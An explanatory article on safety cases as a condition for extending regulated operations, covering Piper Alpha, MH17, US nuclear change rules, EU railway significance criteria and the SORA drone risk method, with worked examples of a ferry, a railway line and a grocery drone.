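# Safety cases as a condition for extending regulated operations to new routes, domains and uses

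## What a safety case is, and why extending an operation raises a separate question

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The system can be a machine, a site, software or a set of working procedures. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military equipment write safety cases, and in some of these industries a regulator must accept the case before work may begin.

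A permission to operate covers an approved scope, meaning the places, conditions, uses and limits within which the operator may work. Operators often want to go beyond it. An airline wants to fly routes farther from the nearest airport, a power company wants more output from a reactor, and a driverless taxi firm wants to expand from city streets to freeways. Regulators differ by industry on whether each extension needs its own safety argument.

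### Claims, argument and evidence

Definitions of a safety case vary little. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) requires the argument for a system's safety to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", and ties it to one particular use and setting. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, refers to a system that is "acceptably safe to operate in a particular context". He writes "acceptably" because nobody can achieve absolute safety, so the operator has to show that the risk is tolerable by some agreed measure. He specifies the context because almost anything becomes dangerous in the wrong hands or the wrong place, which he illustrates with the difficulty of arguing that a house brick is safe.

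The British nuclear regulator expects a trail that runs from claims through arguments to evidence, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022). An invented example shows the parts. Suppose a company runs a passenger ferry across a bay from May to September and wants to add a winter route to an island outside the bay. Its main claim is that the ferry can carry 150 passengers to the island between November and March at an acceptable risk. Nobody can check a statement that broad directly, so the company breaks it into smaller claims, of which these are a few:

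| Claim | Evidence | Argument that links them |
|---|---|---|
| The hull stays stable in the waves on this route | Stability calculations; ten winters of readings from a wave buoy | The calculations hold for waves up to 3 metres. Waves on the most exposed stretch exceed that on about 12 days each winter, so the claim is true if the ferry stays in port on those days |
| The ferry stays in port on those days | A written sailing rule; past forecasts set beside the buoy readings | Forecasts never fell short of the real waves by more than half a metre, so a rule against sailing when the forecast exceeds 2.5 metres leaves enough margin |
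| Passengers can abandon ship in cold and darkness | A timed night drill; data on how fast a fire would spread | Passengers reach covered rafts, without entering the water, before a fire could cut them off |

Companies most often neglect the argument in a safety case. Kelly reviewed many safety cases and found hundreds of pages of fault trees and failure tables, with little explanation of how they related to the safety objectives. Ten winters of wave readings from a buoy, for example, don't show that a ferry is safe unless the safety case also states what wave height the hull can withstand. The reverse fault, an argument without evidence, is easier to spot. The operator bears the burden of proof throughout. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the starting assumption as one of danger, which only a convincing argument can displace.

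A risk assessment is narrower than a safety case. It identifies hazards and estimates how likely and severe each one is. For the ferry, it would cover capsize, fire and a fall overboard. Kelly lists it as one of ten headings in a typical safety case report, alongside the scope, the system description and the measures that control each hazard.

A test result is a piece of evidence, like the night drill. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that engineers make an aircraft engine safe through design decisions over years of development, while firing birds into it is one check among many.

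A certificate records that an authority was satisfied on a certain date, but not why. It does not transfer responsibility either. Pape (1992) wrote that under the British offshore rules, the operator remains as responsible for the installation after the regulator accepts its safety case as it was before. The document itself can also mislead. Kelly, writing about his own field, mentions that a company may have a volume entitled "Safety Case" that contains no persuasive argument.

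### Why old evidence may not cover a new scope

The ferry company will probably open its application with its summer record. Suppose the ferry has made 6,000 crossings without a serious accident. A common rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trips) then puts the risk of a serious accident below about 1 in 2,000 per crossing, with 95 per cent confidence. But the calculation holds only for crossings like those 6,000. A ferry that would capsize in a January gale can have the same July record as one that would survive it, so nobody can use that record to distinguish them.

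Some of the old evidence still applies. The engines are the same, and the six thousand dockings are relevant when a regulator judges the crew. Making the company prove all this again would be wasteful. But the operator has to show openly which evidence still applies and which depended on calm, warm water. The Ministry of Defence similarly expects a contractor who relies on past experience with a system to demonstrate that the experience applies to the updated one.

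For this reason, a well-made safety case has stated limits. Kelly expects the section on scope to state what the argument includes, what it leaves out (sabotage, for instance) and how long it is meant to last. An extension can therefore fall outside the baseline case, the one the regulator has already accepted, without revealing any mistake in it. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case for an AI model, for example, the case lapses once later improvements to the model exceed a set allowance.

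Different kinds of extension put different parts of the baseline case in doubt. An extension by place takes a familiar activity to unfamiliar surroundings, as when a driverless car first drives on a freeway. An extension by operating conditions runs equipment in different weather, at different hours or pressures, or at a greater age. Britain's first generation of nuclear power stations, the Magnox reactors, had an extension by age. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, it became clear in 1980 that the operators meant to run them well past their expected safe life of 20 to 25 years. The original evidence described younger plants, so inspectors and operators responded with the periodic safety review, a re-examination focused particularly on the effects of ageing.

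An extension by use or user changes what the system does or whom it serves, as when an oil platform starts to process gas, or a firm offers hospital patients a chatbot that it built for office staff. The original list of hazards may then be incomplete, and a missing hazard is harder to notice than a wrong number. An extension by scale adds trips, units or output. If each ferry crossing carries a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident, a company that makes 1,000 crossings a year should expect one fatal accident every thousand years, while a company that makes 100,000 should expect one every ten years at the same risk per crossing. Growth can also reduce the safety margins that kept the original figure low, for example when crews work longer shifts.

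Most real proposals combine these kinds of extension. The winter ferry proposal changes both place and conditions. A request to produce more led to a new use for the oil platform whose destruction did most to spread safety cases.

### From Windscale to Piper Alpha

The requirement began in the British nuclear industry. In 1957 a reactor that made plutonium caught fire at Windscale, and Parliament responded with the first Nuclear Installations Act and an inspectorate to enforce it. Feakins and colleagues date the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965. Wilkinson (2002), an Australian offshore safety official, explains in *Safety Cases* that a 1965 Act forbids operating a nuclear plant without a licence, and that a standard condition of the licence requires an adequate safety case. Under today's conditions, a licensee that modifies an existing plant or runs an experiment on it must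 also have documents that justify the safety of doing so.

Chemical plants were the next to need safety cases. In 1974 a badly designed modification failed at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, and the explosion killed 28 people on the site. In 1984, after another chemical disaster, at Seveso in Italy, British regulations required manufacturers who used certain dangerous substances to prepare a safety case. The requirement did not apply to the offshore oil industry.

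Piper Alpha, a platform in the North Sea about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen, began producing oil in December 1976. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha*, the operator, Occidental, asked to raise output and was allowed to on condition that it exported the field's gas instead of burning it off. Engineers added a gas treatment plant to the finished platform, and exports began in December 1978. *Dialogue* (2018), a magazine of the Norwegian petroleum safety regulator, Havtil, instead attributes the conversion to a decline in crude output. The Lloyd's Market Association (2020) describes the work as an extensive modification of the original design, carried out in several phases.

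On 6 July 1988 maintenance workers on the Piper Alpha platform removed a safety valve from a pump and could not refit it before their shift ended. The Crown argued at the later inquiry that the night shift, unaware of this, tried to restart the pump, and that condensate, a flammable liquid that separates from the gas, escaped where the valve had been. Sylvester-Evans (1990), whose firm investigated the causes for the Crown, estimated in *"Background" to the Piper Alpha Tragedy* that as little as 45 kilograms of fuel may have fed the first explosion. The explosion broke through the wall between the gas compressors and the module that held the control room. The wall could resist a fire for six hours, but its designers had not rated it for an explosion. Twenty minutes later a pipeline carrying gas from a neighbouring platform burst, and a fireball more than 150 metres across engulfed the structure.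 Of the 226 people on board, 165 died, as did two members of a rescue boat's crew.

The conversion to gas export only partly explains the disaster. The compressors beside the control room were original equipment, and the module that Occidental had added for gas treatment was shut down for maintenance that week, so the platform was running much as it had at first. But the gas pipelines to other installations fed the later and larger fires. British law at the time did not require Occidental to set out, in one argument, whether walls and escape routes planned in 1973 still suited a platform at the centre of a gas network.

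The government appointed the Scottish judge Lord Cullen to hold a public inquiry. According to Hansard (1990), the parliamentary record, the energy secretary John Wakeham presented Cullen's report to MPs on 12 November 1990 and accepted its conclusions. Cullen traced the disaster to poor communication and weak management control. Government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly, found faults and secured a conviction, but the inspection system put too little weight on auditing how Occidental managed safety. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) quotes the first of the report's 106 recommendations, that operators should submit a safety case for each installation. New installations were not to start work until the regulator had accepted their safety cases.

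The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations followed in November 1992. According to the Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), they took effect on 31 May 1993, and after a transition period ending on 30 November 1995 it became unlawful to operate in British waters without an accepted case. The operator had to show that its management systems were adequate and that it had reduced the risk from major accidents to the lowest level reasonably practicable.

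Wilkinson describes a 1970s platform that its operator had modified to receive an extra pipeline from another field. While preparing the new safety case, staff realised that long stretches of pressure-relief piping had no emergency shutdown valves, and that a failure there would have had major consequences. The operator spent about £6 million fixing the problem. This is a single anecdote, but the operator had already extended the operation, and the serious hazard was discovered only when staff had to write down the argument that the platform was safe.

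### What a regulator can do about an extension

When an operator wants to extend its scope, a regulator has broadly four options:

- **Prior approval on a safety case.** The operator may not begin until the regulator has accepted a safety case that covers the extension.
- **Prior approval against fixed rules or tests.** The operator may begin once it has shown that it meets requirements that the regulator wrote in advance.
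- **Assessment by the operator.** The operator judges the change under its own procedures, keeps a record and goes ahead.
- **Permission with later correction.** The operator goes ahead, and the regulator relies on monitoring, on recalls and on legal liability for harm.

Some regimes take an intermediate approach. Under the 1984 chemical-plant regulations, for example, manufacturers wrote a safety case that the regulator never formally accepted, but the regulator could keep demanding improvements until it was satisfied with the information.

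Those who favour approval on a safety case hold that the next major accident will probably not resemble the last. In *The Development of Safety Legislation*, a lecture given six years after his report, Cullen (1996) argued that such accidents tend to come from several factors coinciding, so the operator has to search for hazards systematically. Wilkinson adds that nobody knows an installation as well as the people who run it, and that they learn most from preparing the case. People who want certainty prefer fixed rules, because operators know what the law requires and inspectors can recognise a breach and treat everyone alike. Fixed rules suit some hazards very well. In 1862 a broken engine beam blocked the only shaft of Hartley Colliery and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later the law required at least two outlets from every seam, and mine owners could comply without writing a safety argument.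 Wilkinson also cites detailed British rules of 1965 on power presses, which many people credited with a dramatic fall in accidents, though he doubts that anyone studied the causes closely and thinks active inspectors were essential.

One argument for leaving the assessment to the operator is that it keeps the operator responsible for safety. Cullen recalls that a British advisory committee on major hazards warned in 1979 that heavily interventionist licensing tends to shift responsibility away from the operator and discourage innovation. Another argument is that it reduces paperwork. In the 1995 evaluation, offshore managers told researchers that submission and acceptance were unduly bureaucratic, and one complained of writing separate cases for installations of identical design. Allowing an operation first and correcting faults later is most attractive where the possible harm is small and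 reversible, because real operation yields evidence that nobody can gather beforehand and a long wait may do more harm than the faults it prevents. Cullen noted that British workplace law already governs the vast majority of undertakings through general duties, which prosecutors can enforce after a breach, and requires advance permission only for the few activities whose hazards seem too great for anything less.

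## Which changes need approval first

Staff at a power station or railway company replace equipment, rewrite procedures or change timetables almost every day, and a regulator who had to approve every change would have time for little else. Any regime with prior approval therefore needs a trigger, a test for which changes must wait for the regulator's agreement. The operator usually applies this test to its own plans first, so the regulator may never look closely at a change the operator has judged minor.

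### Eight questions for an American reactor

The baseline case of an American nuclear plant is a document called the final safety analysis report. When engineers want to alter equipment or procedures that the report describes, they check whether the change would also alter the technical specifications, a set of operating limits in the plant's licence. If so, the plant needs a licence amendment from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). If not, the engineers turn to section 50.59 of the federal nuclear regulations. The current text, eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, amounts to eight questions. Would the change:

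1. make an accident that the report covers more frequent, by more than a minimal amount?
2. make a malfunction of equipment important to safety more likely, by more than a minimal amount?
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse?
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse?
5. make possible a type of accident that the report does not cover?
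6. make possible a malfunction with a result that the report does not cover?
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the metal tubes around the fuel?
8. depart from a method of calculation on which the safety analysis relies?

If any answer is "yes", the plant must obtain an amendment before it makes the change. Otherwise, it can go ahead without prior approval, but it must keep a written evaluation that justifies the decision. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a report briefly describing each change made this way.

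The plant may therefore raise a known risk slightly without approval, but it needs approval for a change that could cause a new type of accident, because the safety report does not analyse accidents that nobody foresaw. The question about methods is included because a plant could otherwise make a risky change look harmless by switching to a more favourable calculation.

Suppose a plant wants to replace an emergency cooling pump with a model that needs 12 seconds to reach full flow instead of 10. If the safety report assumes 15 seconds, the accident analysis still holds, so the slower start is probably no obstacle. But if software controls the new pump and the old one had none, the engineers must also consider whether one software fault could stop every pump at once. Such a fault may be a malfunction with a new result, in which case the plant needs an amendment.

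The eight questions do not apply to a power uprate, which is a permanent increase in a reactor's permitted output, because the licence states the maximum power. The plant therefore needs a licence amendment however small the increase. The smallest uprates, below 2 per cent, rely on more accurate measurement, which lets the plant run closer to a limit that engineers have already analysed. "Stretch" uprates of up to about 7 per cent use margins in the original design. Larger uprates, up to about 20 per cent, usually need major new equipment.

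Once the plant has applied, NRC staff use another test to decide whether the amendment can take effect before any hearing that opponents request. According to the wording reproduced in FindLaw's *Issuance of amendment*, it can if it would not significantly increase the probability or consequences of a known accident, create a new kind of accident, or significantly reduce a margin of safety. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* reports that new rules, for cases announced from 3 December 2026, put contested hearings on the two smaller kinds of uprate on an expedited track. Hearings on other licence amendments generally follow a slower track, usually with a 12-month schedule.

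### British modifications: what if the change is a mistake?

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses Licence Condition 22 to require each site to grade its modifications by safety significance, rather than putting an equivalent list of questions in its licences. ONR's guide for inspectors, *LC22*, defines a modification broadly, as any alteration, including repairs, to buildings, plants, operations, processes or safety cases.

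The top category contains proposals that could substantially increase radiological risk "if poorly conceived or executed". One example is a proposal that could expose people beyond the site to more than 5 millisieverts, roughly two years of natural background radiation in Britain. These proposals usually need ONR's approval beforehand. The company can use its own lighter checks for less significant modifications, although ONR may order it to halt any modification.

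American engineers predict what a proposed change will do, while British engineers grade it by what would happen if that prediction were wrong. At Flixborough, staff fitted a temporary pipe to bypass a cracked reactor so that production could resume, and the pipe failed. They trusted the pipe, so they would probably have said that it didn't make an accident more likely. If someone had asked what would happen if they had designed it badly, they would have had to consider tonnes of hot, flammable liquid escaping, which is what happened. The pipe was meant to last only a few months, and ONR's guide applies the same controls to temporary modifications as to permanent ones.

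Under the current 2015 regulations, a British offshore operator must keep its safety case up to date and can make most revisions itself. If a revision makes a "material change" to the case, the operator must send the revised version to the regulator, normally at least three months ahead, and wait for acceptance. The regulations do not define "material", so operators have to interpret it. Official guidance gives examples, including new activities on an installation, moving it to another location and using it beyond its original design life. The conversion of Piper Alpha to gas export would very probably count as a material change.

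### Six criteria on European railways

European railway companies also judge their own changes, using the criteria in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013). Suppose a company runs passenger trains on lowland lines and wants to start an hourly service on a 60-kilometre mountain line. The line belongs to someone else and has steep descents and a long tunnel.

The company checks first whether its country has its own rule on which changes are significant, and finds none. It then considers whether the new service could affect safety at all. If it could not, the company would have nothing more to do under the regulation. Here it obviously could, so the company's experts work through the six criteria:

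| Criterion | What the company finds | Does it suggest a significant change? |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of failure: the credible worst case, allowing for outside safety barriers | A fire on a full train in the tunnel. There are escape passages, but 300 people would have to reach them through smoke | Yes, strongly |
| Novelty, either for the industry or for the company | Other companies use long tunnels daily. This company's drivers never have | Yes |
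| Complexity | The trains are the same, but the signalling differs and the tunnel's owner must share an emergency plan | To some extent |
| Inability to monitor the change and intervene | Recorders on each train show its speed and braking | No |
| Inability to reverse the change | The company could withdraw the service overnight | No |
| Additionality: recent safety-related changes that the company judged not significant | It removed the second crew member last year and now inspects brakes less often. Both matter more on this line | Yes |

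The regulation has no scoring system, and two competent managers could weigh this table differently. This company decides that the worst case alone makes the change significant.

The company must now define the system it is changing, list the hazards and show that each risk is acceptable. It can do this by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one that experience has shown to be safe, or estimating the risk directly. A code of practice may be enough for braking on the descents, but evacuating a smoky tunnel with one crew member probably needs its own risk estimate. An independent assessment body then examines the process and the results. This body can be part of the company, provided it is competent, independent and formally accredited or recognised.

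Under the regulation, the company itself gives the change its "safety acceptance", based on the assessor's report, so the regulator has not yet approved anything. But a train company also holds a safety certificate, and European law requires an update whenever the type or extent of its operation changes substantially. The mountain service may well be such a change, in which case the company also needs the certifying authority's agreement. The European Commission lets the company choose the national safety authority as its assessor in such a case, if the authority offers that service.

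If the managers had judged the change not significant, they would only have needed to keep adequate records of their reasons. The company would still have had to apply the separate "substantially" test for the certificate.

### Airlines, and a change that no airline made

Airlines have more freedom over individual routes. International standards require each airline to have a safety management system, which includes a procedure for identifying changes that may affect safety and controlling the risks. An airline normally assesses the change itself when it adds a city within a region where it already has permission to fly. The authority must still approve some extensions. In the European Union, for example, an airline needs prior approval for a change that affects the scope of its certificate or its operations specifications, which set out where and how it may fly.

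Regulators have good reasons to leave most routes to the airline. Dispatchers change flight paths every day because of wind, storms and traffic, and no regulator could review each change in time. The aircraft, the crew's training and the rules of air traffic control also stay largely the same from one route to another. But the arrangement depends on the airline noticing that something has changed.

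On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. The Boeing 777 was flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur along an established airway at 33,000 feet. Ukrainian forces had been fighting armed separatists in the area below for about three months. On 14 July a military transport plane was shot down there, and the Ukrainian authorities raised the ceiling of the airspace closed to civil aircraft from 26,000 to 32,000 feet, leaving the airspace above that open. The Dutch Safety Board, which investigated the crash, counted 160 airliners that flew over the area on 17 July before the airspace closed. It concluded that Ukraine had sufficient reason to close the airspace completely, and that airlines, including Malaysia Airlines, had assumed that open airspace was safe.

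The route became dangerous because of what other people did on the ground, while Malaysia Airlines' aircraft, crew procedures and permission to use the airway stayed the same. Neither the American questions nor the European railway criteria would have caught such a hazard, because both start from a change the operator proposes. The closure of the lower airspace could have triggered a reassessment of the flights above it, if airlines had treated the closure as evidence of powerful weapons below.

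The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, has since published a manual on assessing flights over or near conflict zones. It highlights factors outside the airline's control, such as which weapons are present and how well their operators can recognise a civil aircraft. Better guidance does not ensure that anyone acts quickly. On 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq, Iranian air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just taken off from Tehran, killing 176 people.

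### Vague words and overlong lists

Most of these triggers rest on words like "significant", "material" or "minimal", and an operator under commercial pressure has a reason to interpret them so that its change doesn't need approval. Strict wording can be just as hard to apply. Until 1999, an American nuclear plant needed approval for a change if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased". Taken literally, that covered even an increase too small to measure, and plants did not apply the criteria consistently. The NRC (1999) responded with the current eight questions and the principle that a minimal increase is acceptable.

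"Minimal" is still a matter of judgement, and NRC now wants to let plants replace some of that judgement with a number. Its July 2026 proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, set out an optional way to answer the questions about the frequency of accidents and the likelihood of malfunctions. A plant could use its probabilistic risk assessment, a computer model that combines the possible failures into an estimate of how often a serious accident would occur. According to *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, 2026), written by a panel of experts that advises the commission, a change would have to add less than one in two million to the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core, and less than a tenth of that to the yearly chance of a large early release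 of radioactive material.

A plant would also have to show that it had kept adequate safety margins and defence in depth, meaning enough layers of protection that one failure does not lead to disaster. The committee supports the proposal but found little guidance on how a plant should judge these, and neither can be measured by a single number. NRC staff now check such judgements when they review an amendment request, but under the new route the plant would make them alone. The committee therefore recommended that staff focus on these judgements in their early audits of changes that plants approve for themselves.

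The NRC has also proposed to relax the question about methods for plants that have an approved programme for testing their computer models. It argues that the present rule discourages plants from adopting more accurate tools by requiring an amendment to use them. This is a fair complaint, but a plant could then change both its equipment and the model it uses to judge that equipment. Much would depend on how well the approved programme works.

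A regulator can avoid vague words by listing the changes that need approval, as California does with seven changes to driverless car services. Operators then know when they must apply. But whoever writes the list can include only the changes they foresee, and if they try to include everything, reviewers spend time on trivial requests. This happened at Vogtle in Georgia, where a power company built two reactors to a design that the NRC had already certified. The information in such a design that the builder has the least freedom to change is called Tier 1. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC found that some applicants had put more into Tier 1 than necessary, and that some of Vogtle's requests to change it "may not have been important to safety". The NRC now proposes to let builders depart from some of these details without an exemption. Another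 remedy, which medical device regulators use, is to agree on certain future changes in advance.

### Large changes in small pieces

A clear threshold gives operators a reason to keep each change just below it. The railway company could open its mountain line as four separate 15-kilometre extensions. Each would look much like the service next to it, and by the time the trains reached the tunnel, the company could describe its drivers as experienced on mountain lines.

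Dividing a project into stages is often sensible, because engineers can test one part before they begin the next. ONR's inspectors therefore don't object to stages, but they check that a site has assessed the overall effect and has not inappropriately subdivided a high-category modification. Where necessary, they expect one "master" proposal that covers every stage. On European railways the additionality criterion serves a similar purpose, since a company must count its recent minor changes together with the new one. But the regulation does not specify how far back "recent" goes. It also refers only to changes to the system under assessment, and the company sets that system's boundary. If the company treats crew numbers and brake inspections as separate systems, it may never count changes to the two together.

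Small changes can also add up when nobody intends to evade approval. An American plant compares each new change with its safety report as updated, including the changes it has already approved for itself, so the baseline gradually moves. Industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed slows this for radiation doses. A plant may treat an increase in the calculated dose from an accident as minimal if it uses no more than a tenth of the remaining gap to the regulatory limit. If the limit is 25 units and the calculated dose is 5, the first change may add 2 units, the next 1.8, and so on. The dose never reaches the limit, but after ten such changes it has risen to about 18, and the plant needed no approval on this ground for any of them.

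The proposed route for calculated risk would limit the increase from each change and cap the overall risk of core damage at just under one in 10,000 per year. A plant that starts at one in 50,000 could add half as much risk again with about 20 changes that each come close to the individual limit, and it would need about 160 to reach the cap. It could therefore lose most of its margin long before the cap stopped it. A limit on the total increase since the regulator last reviewed the plant would take effect sooner. Regulators face a similar problem with AI systems, which developers update often.

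Modifications can combine to create risks that are missed when their separate effects are added up. For example, one may narrow an escape route and another may bring more people into the same area, although neither matters much alone. ONR's inspectors look for such combinations and expect each site to keep a register of current and planned modifications so that staff can notice conflicts. Even a complete register shows only what has changed, so someone still has to consider whether the safety argument for the whole plant is sound.

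British offshore operators must review the entire safety case at least every five years, whether or not they have made a material change. For British nuclear sites, ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) lists periodic review as a licence condition separate from the control of modifications, and sites usually carry out a major review every ten years. American reactors have no equivalent. The closest is licence renewal, which concentrates on ageing. The NRC has proposed extending renewals from 20 years to 40, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

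Periodic reviews work well for slow changes such as corrosion, a growing town beside a plant or a long series of minor modifications. They would not have protected the passengers of MH17, because the danger over eastern Ukraine grew within weeks. When an assumption can fail that fast, the operator has to decide beforehand which events would cast doubt on it and who has the authority to stop the operation if one occurs.

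## How the case for an extension is built

When a change needs approval, the operator has to build an argument for it. Suppose a company delivers groceries by drone to a group of villages and wants to add a suburb of the nearest city. Its drone weighs 12 kilograms, measures 2.5 metres across and can fly at 30 metres per second. It flies about 100 metres up, beyond its pilot's sight. The aviation authority has already accepted a safety case for the villages, so the company starts from that baseline case and works out what adding the suburb would change.

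### From the baseline case to a new claim

The company's staff list every assumption the baseline case depends on, including those that nobody wrote down because they seemed obvious, and consider whether each one still holds. The maintenance schedule for the motors probably does. But one assumption is that a drone without power will come down in a field, and over the suburb it would come down on a road or in a garden. Another is that other aircraft rarely fly so low, but police and ambulance helicopters do so over cities. Village customers also collect their parcels from a fenced landing pad, while suburban customers want them lowered onto the lawn.

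Staff can then look for the hazards that each broken assumption creates or makes worse. Loss of power is an old hazard that gets worse because more people are underneath. New hazards include a child running to grab the parcel and a tether catching on a telephone wire. People who have only flown over fields tend to overlook these new hazards, so the company should bring in people who know the suburb, such as the electricity firm's engineers and local helicopter pilots.

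The company then chooses its controls. The best option is to avoid a hazard altogether, for example by routing flights along a river. Where the company can't do that, it can limit the harm with a parachute. Instructions to pilots are usually the weakest control, because they depend on someone remembering them in an emergency. A control can also create a new hazard. A drone under a parachute falls slowly but drifts with the wind, so the company has to redraw the area where the drone might land and reassess who lives there.

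Until this point, the company could not know which evidence it needed. If it claims that the parachute opens in time from 100 metres, a hundred successful releases from 300 metres prove little. After gathering the evidence, the company writes down the remaining risk and the limits of its claim, which might be up to 60 deliveries a day, in daylight, in winds below 10 metres per second, and never near a crowd. Narrow limits make the claim easier to support and make it clear where the next extension begins.

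### Drawing the argument

A long written argument is hard to check because readers can lose the step from one claim to the next between chapters. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way to draw the argument as a diagram. Researchers at the University of York developed it in the 1990s, including Kelly, who found many safety cases full of unexplained fault trees.

The company's diagram starts at the top with a rectangle, the shape for a goal, or claim: "The drone can deliver in the suburb at an acceptable risk to people on the ground." An arrow with a hollow head leads sideways to a rounded box containing the context, which is a map of the suburb and the limits on wind and daylight. An arrow with a solid head leads down to a parallelogram, the shape for a strategy: "Argue separately about how often the drone falls and how much harm a fall does." Two more rectangles are below it. The left one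 contains the claim that the drone very rarely goes out of control, above a circle, the shape for evidence, labeled "flight records and failure analysis". The right one contains the claim that a falling drone rarely kills anyone, above a circle for the parachute tests. An oval beside the parallelogram, marked with an A, contains an assumption: "Whatever makes the drone fall does not also disable the parachute."

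The whole argument depends on the statement in the oval, which would be easy to miss in a 200-page document. If one battery powers both the motors and the parachute release, a single failure can undermine both halves of the argument. For an extension, staff replace the villages with the suburb in the context box, then follow the arrows down and check each item against the new setting. The flight records on the left come from the villages, so someone has to justify using them for the suburb.

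However, a company can use the notation to draw an arrow from poor evidence to an ambitious claim, and a neat diagram can make a weak argument look complete.

### A ready-made argument for drones

GSN also does not specify how much evidence is enough. Drone regulators have tried to settle that in advance with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a ten-step method that leads from a description of the flight to a list of required evidence. It covers drone flights that are too risky for general rules but not risky enough to need the kind of certification airliners go through. JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators, wrote the method, and *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024) is the current version.

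The European Union adopted version 2.5 of the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) in September 2025. The text is in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) adapted the same version, and its text took effect on 23 April 2025, according to its *Publication of CAP722B Edition 5, UK SORA AMC/GM and RPC AMC/GM* (2025). The British text replaced what FlightGlobal describes as the previous Operating Safety Case method. The CAA revised its text in July 2026.

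The company begins with the ground risk class, a score that rises with the drone's size and top speed and with the number of people below. It must use the most crowded part of the area where the drone could fly or fall, not the average. Each higher population band generally means about ten times as many people and adds one point. A measure that cuts the risk to people roughly tenfold subtracts one point. If the final score is above 7, the method does not cover the flight.

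The air risk class runs from a, where crewed aircraft almost never fly, to d, where the drone is most likely to meet them. A table combines the ground and air risk classes into a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from I to VI. At a higher SAIL, the operator must show more convincingly that the drone will stay under control. The SAIL determines how well the operator must meet each of 17 operational safety objectives, on matters such as maintenance, crew training, the control link and bad weather. The method is meant to keep deaths on the ground below one per million flight hours.

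SORA rates a measure on its integrity, which is how well it works, and its assurance, which is how sure anyone can be of that. The measure's robustness is the lower of the two. For low assurance, the operator generally just declares that the measure works. For medium assurance, the operator normally supplies evidence, and for high assurance, the authority or a body it has designated verifies the claim. An excellent parachute supported only by the operator's declaration therefore has low robustness, and a parachute with low robustness does not lower the ground score.

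EASA advises operators to agree on the SAIL with the authority before collecting evidence, because collecting it for the wrong SAIL would waste a lot of money. In the UK, the CAA assesses and charges for each application in two phases and decides the SAIL at the end of the first, according to its *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*.

### Moving the drone into the suburb

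The villages have fewer than 500 people per square kilometre, which EASA describes as sparsely populated, and the suburb has about 3,000. These are the scores from EASA's tables:

| | Villages | Suburb, same drone | Suburb, with a parachute | Suburb, with a parachute and proof of quiet airspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population band (people per km²) | under 500 | under 5,000 | under 5,000 | under 5,000 |
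| Initial ground risk class | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Credit for people indoors | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Credit for the parachute | none | none | −1 | −1 |
| Final ground risk class | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Air risk class | b | c | c | b |
| SAIL | III | IV | IV | III |

In both places, the company can claim the credit for people indoors, because buildings shelter most people most of the time and EASA generally accepts that a drone under 25 kilograms won't break through a roof. The air risk class rises along with the ground risk. In uncontrolled airspace below 500 feet (about 150 metres), SORA's chart gives class b over rural land and class c over built-up areas.

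A parachute brings the ground risk class back to 4 if the company can show that it cuts the risk to people by about 90 per cent. But the SAIL stays at IV, because any flight in air class c has a SAIL of at least IV, however few people are below. A ground risk class of 5 also leads to SAIL IV, even in quiet airspace, so the company needs both the parachute and quiet airspace to get a lower SAIL.

To lower the air risk class, the grocery firm could post observers on the ground to keep the drone in sight and watch for other aircraft, but it could hardly afford to do this along its routes. Otherwise it would have to gather local traffic data and show that aircraft seldom use the airspace. In Britain it would have had this problem in the villages too. The CAA generally starts uncontrolled airspace at class c, even over open country, because unknown aircraft may fly low there without warning. However,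 the UK CAA's *Annex C* lets an operator argue that a specific remote place has much less traffic.

If the company accepts SAIL IV instead, ten of the 17 objectives become stricter. Four of them show how the evidence changes:

| Objective | Villages, SAIL III | Suburb, SAIL IV |
|---|---|---|
| The operator is competent | The authority audits the company before its first flight | The company holds a formal operator's certificate |
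| The drone copes with failures | The designer analyses the hazards and states that it has minimised them | The designer also plans how to detect and manage failures, and EASA verifies the design |
| Essential parts meet an aircraft design standard | The company does not have to show this | EASA verifies it |
| The control link is good enough | The company and the designer declare that it is | EASA verifies it |

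EASA associates SAIL IV with less than one loss of control per 10,000 flying hours, and its figures for SAIL III imply about one per 1,000. A drone flying over roughly ten times as many people should go out of control a tenth as often.

The largest practical difference between SAIL III and SAIL IV is who vouches for the drone. At SAIL III the authority may accept the designer's own statement, but at SAIL IV EASA has to issue a design verification report, for which the designer must apply. Eight of the ten stricter objectives depend at least partly on the designer, so a company that bought its drones may depend on a manufacturer with little interest in the extension.

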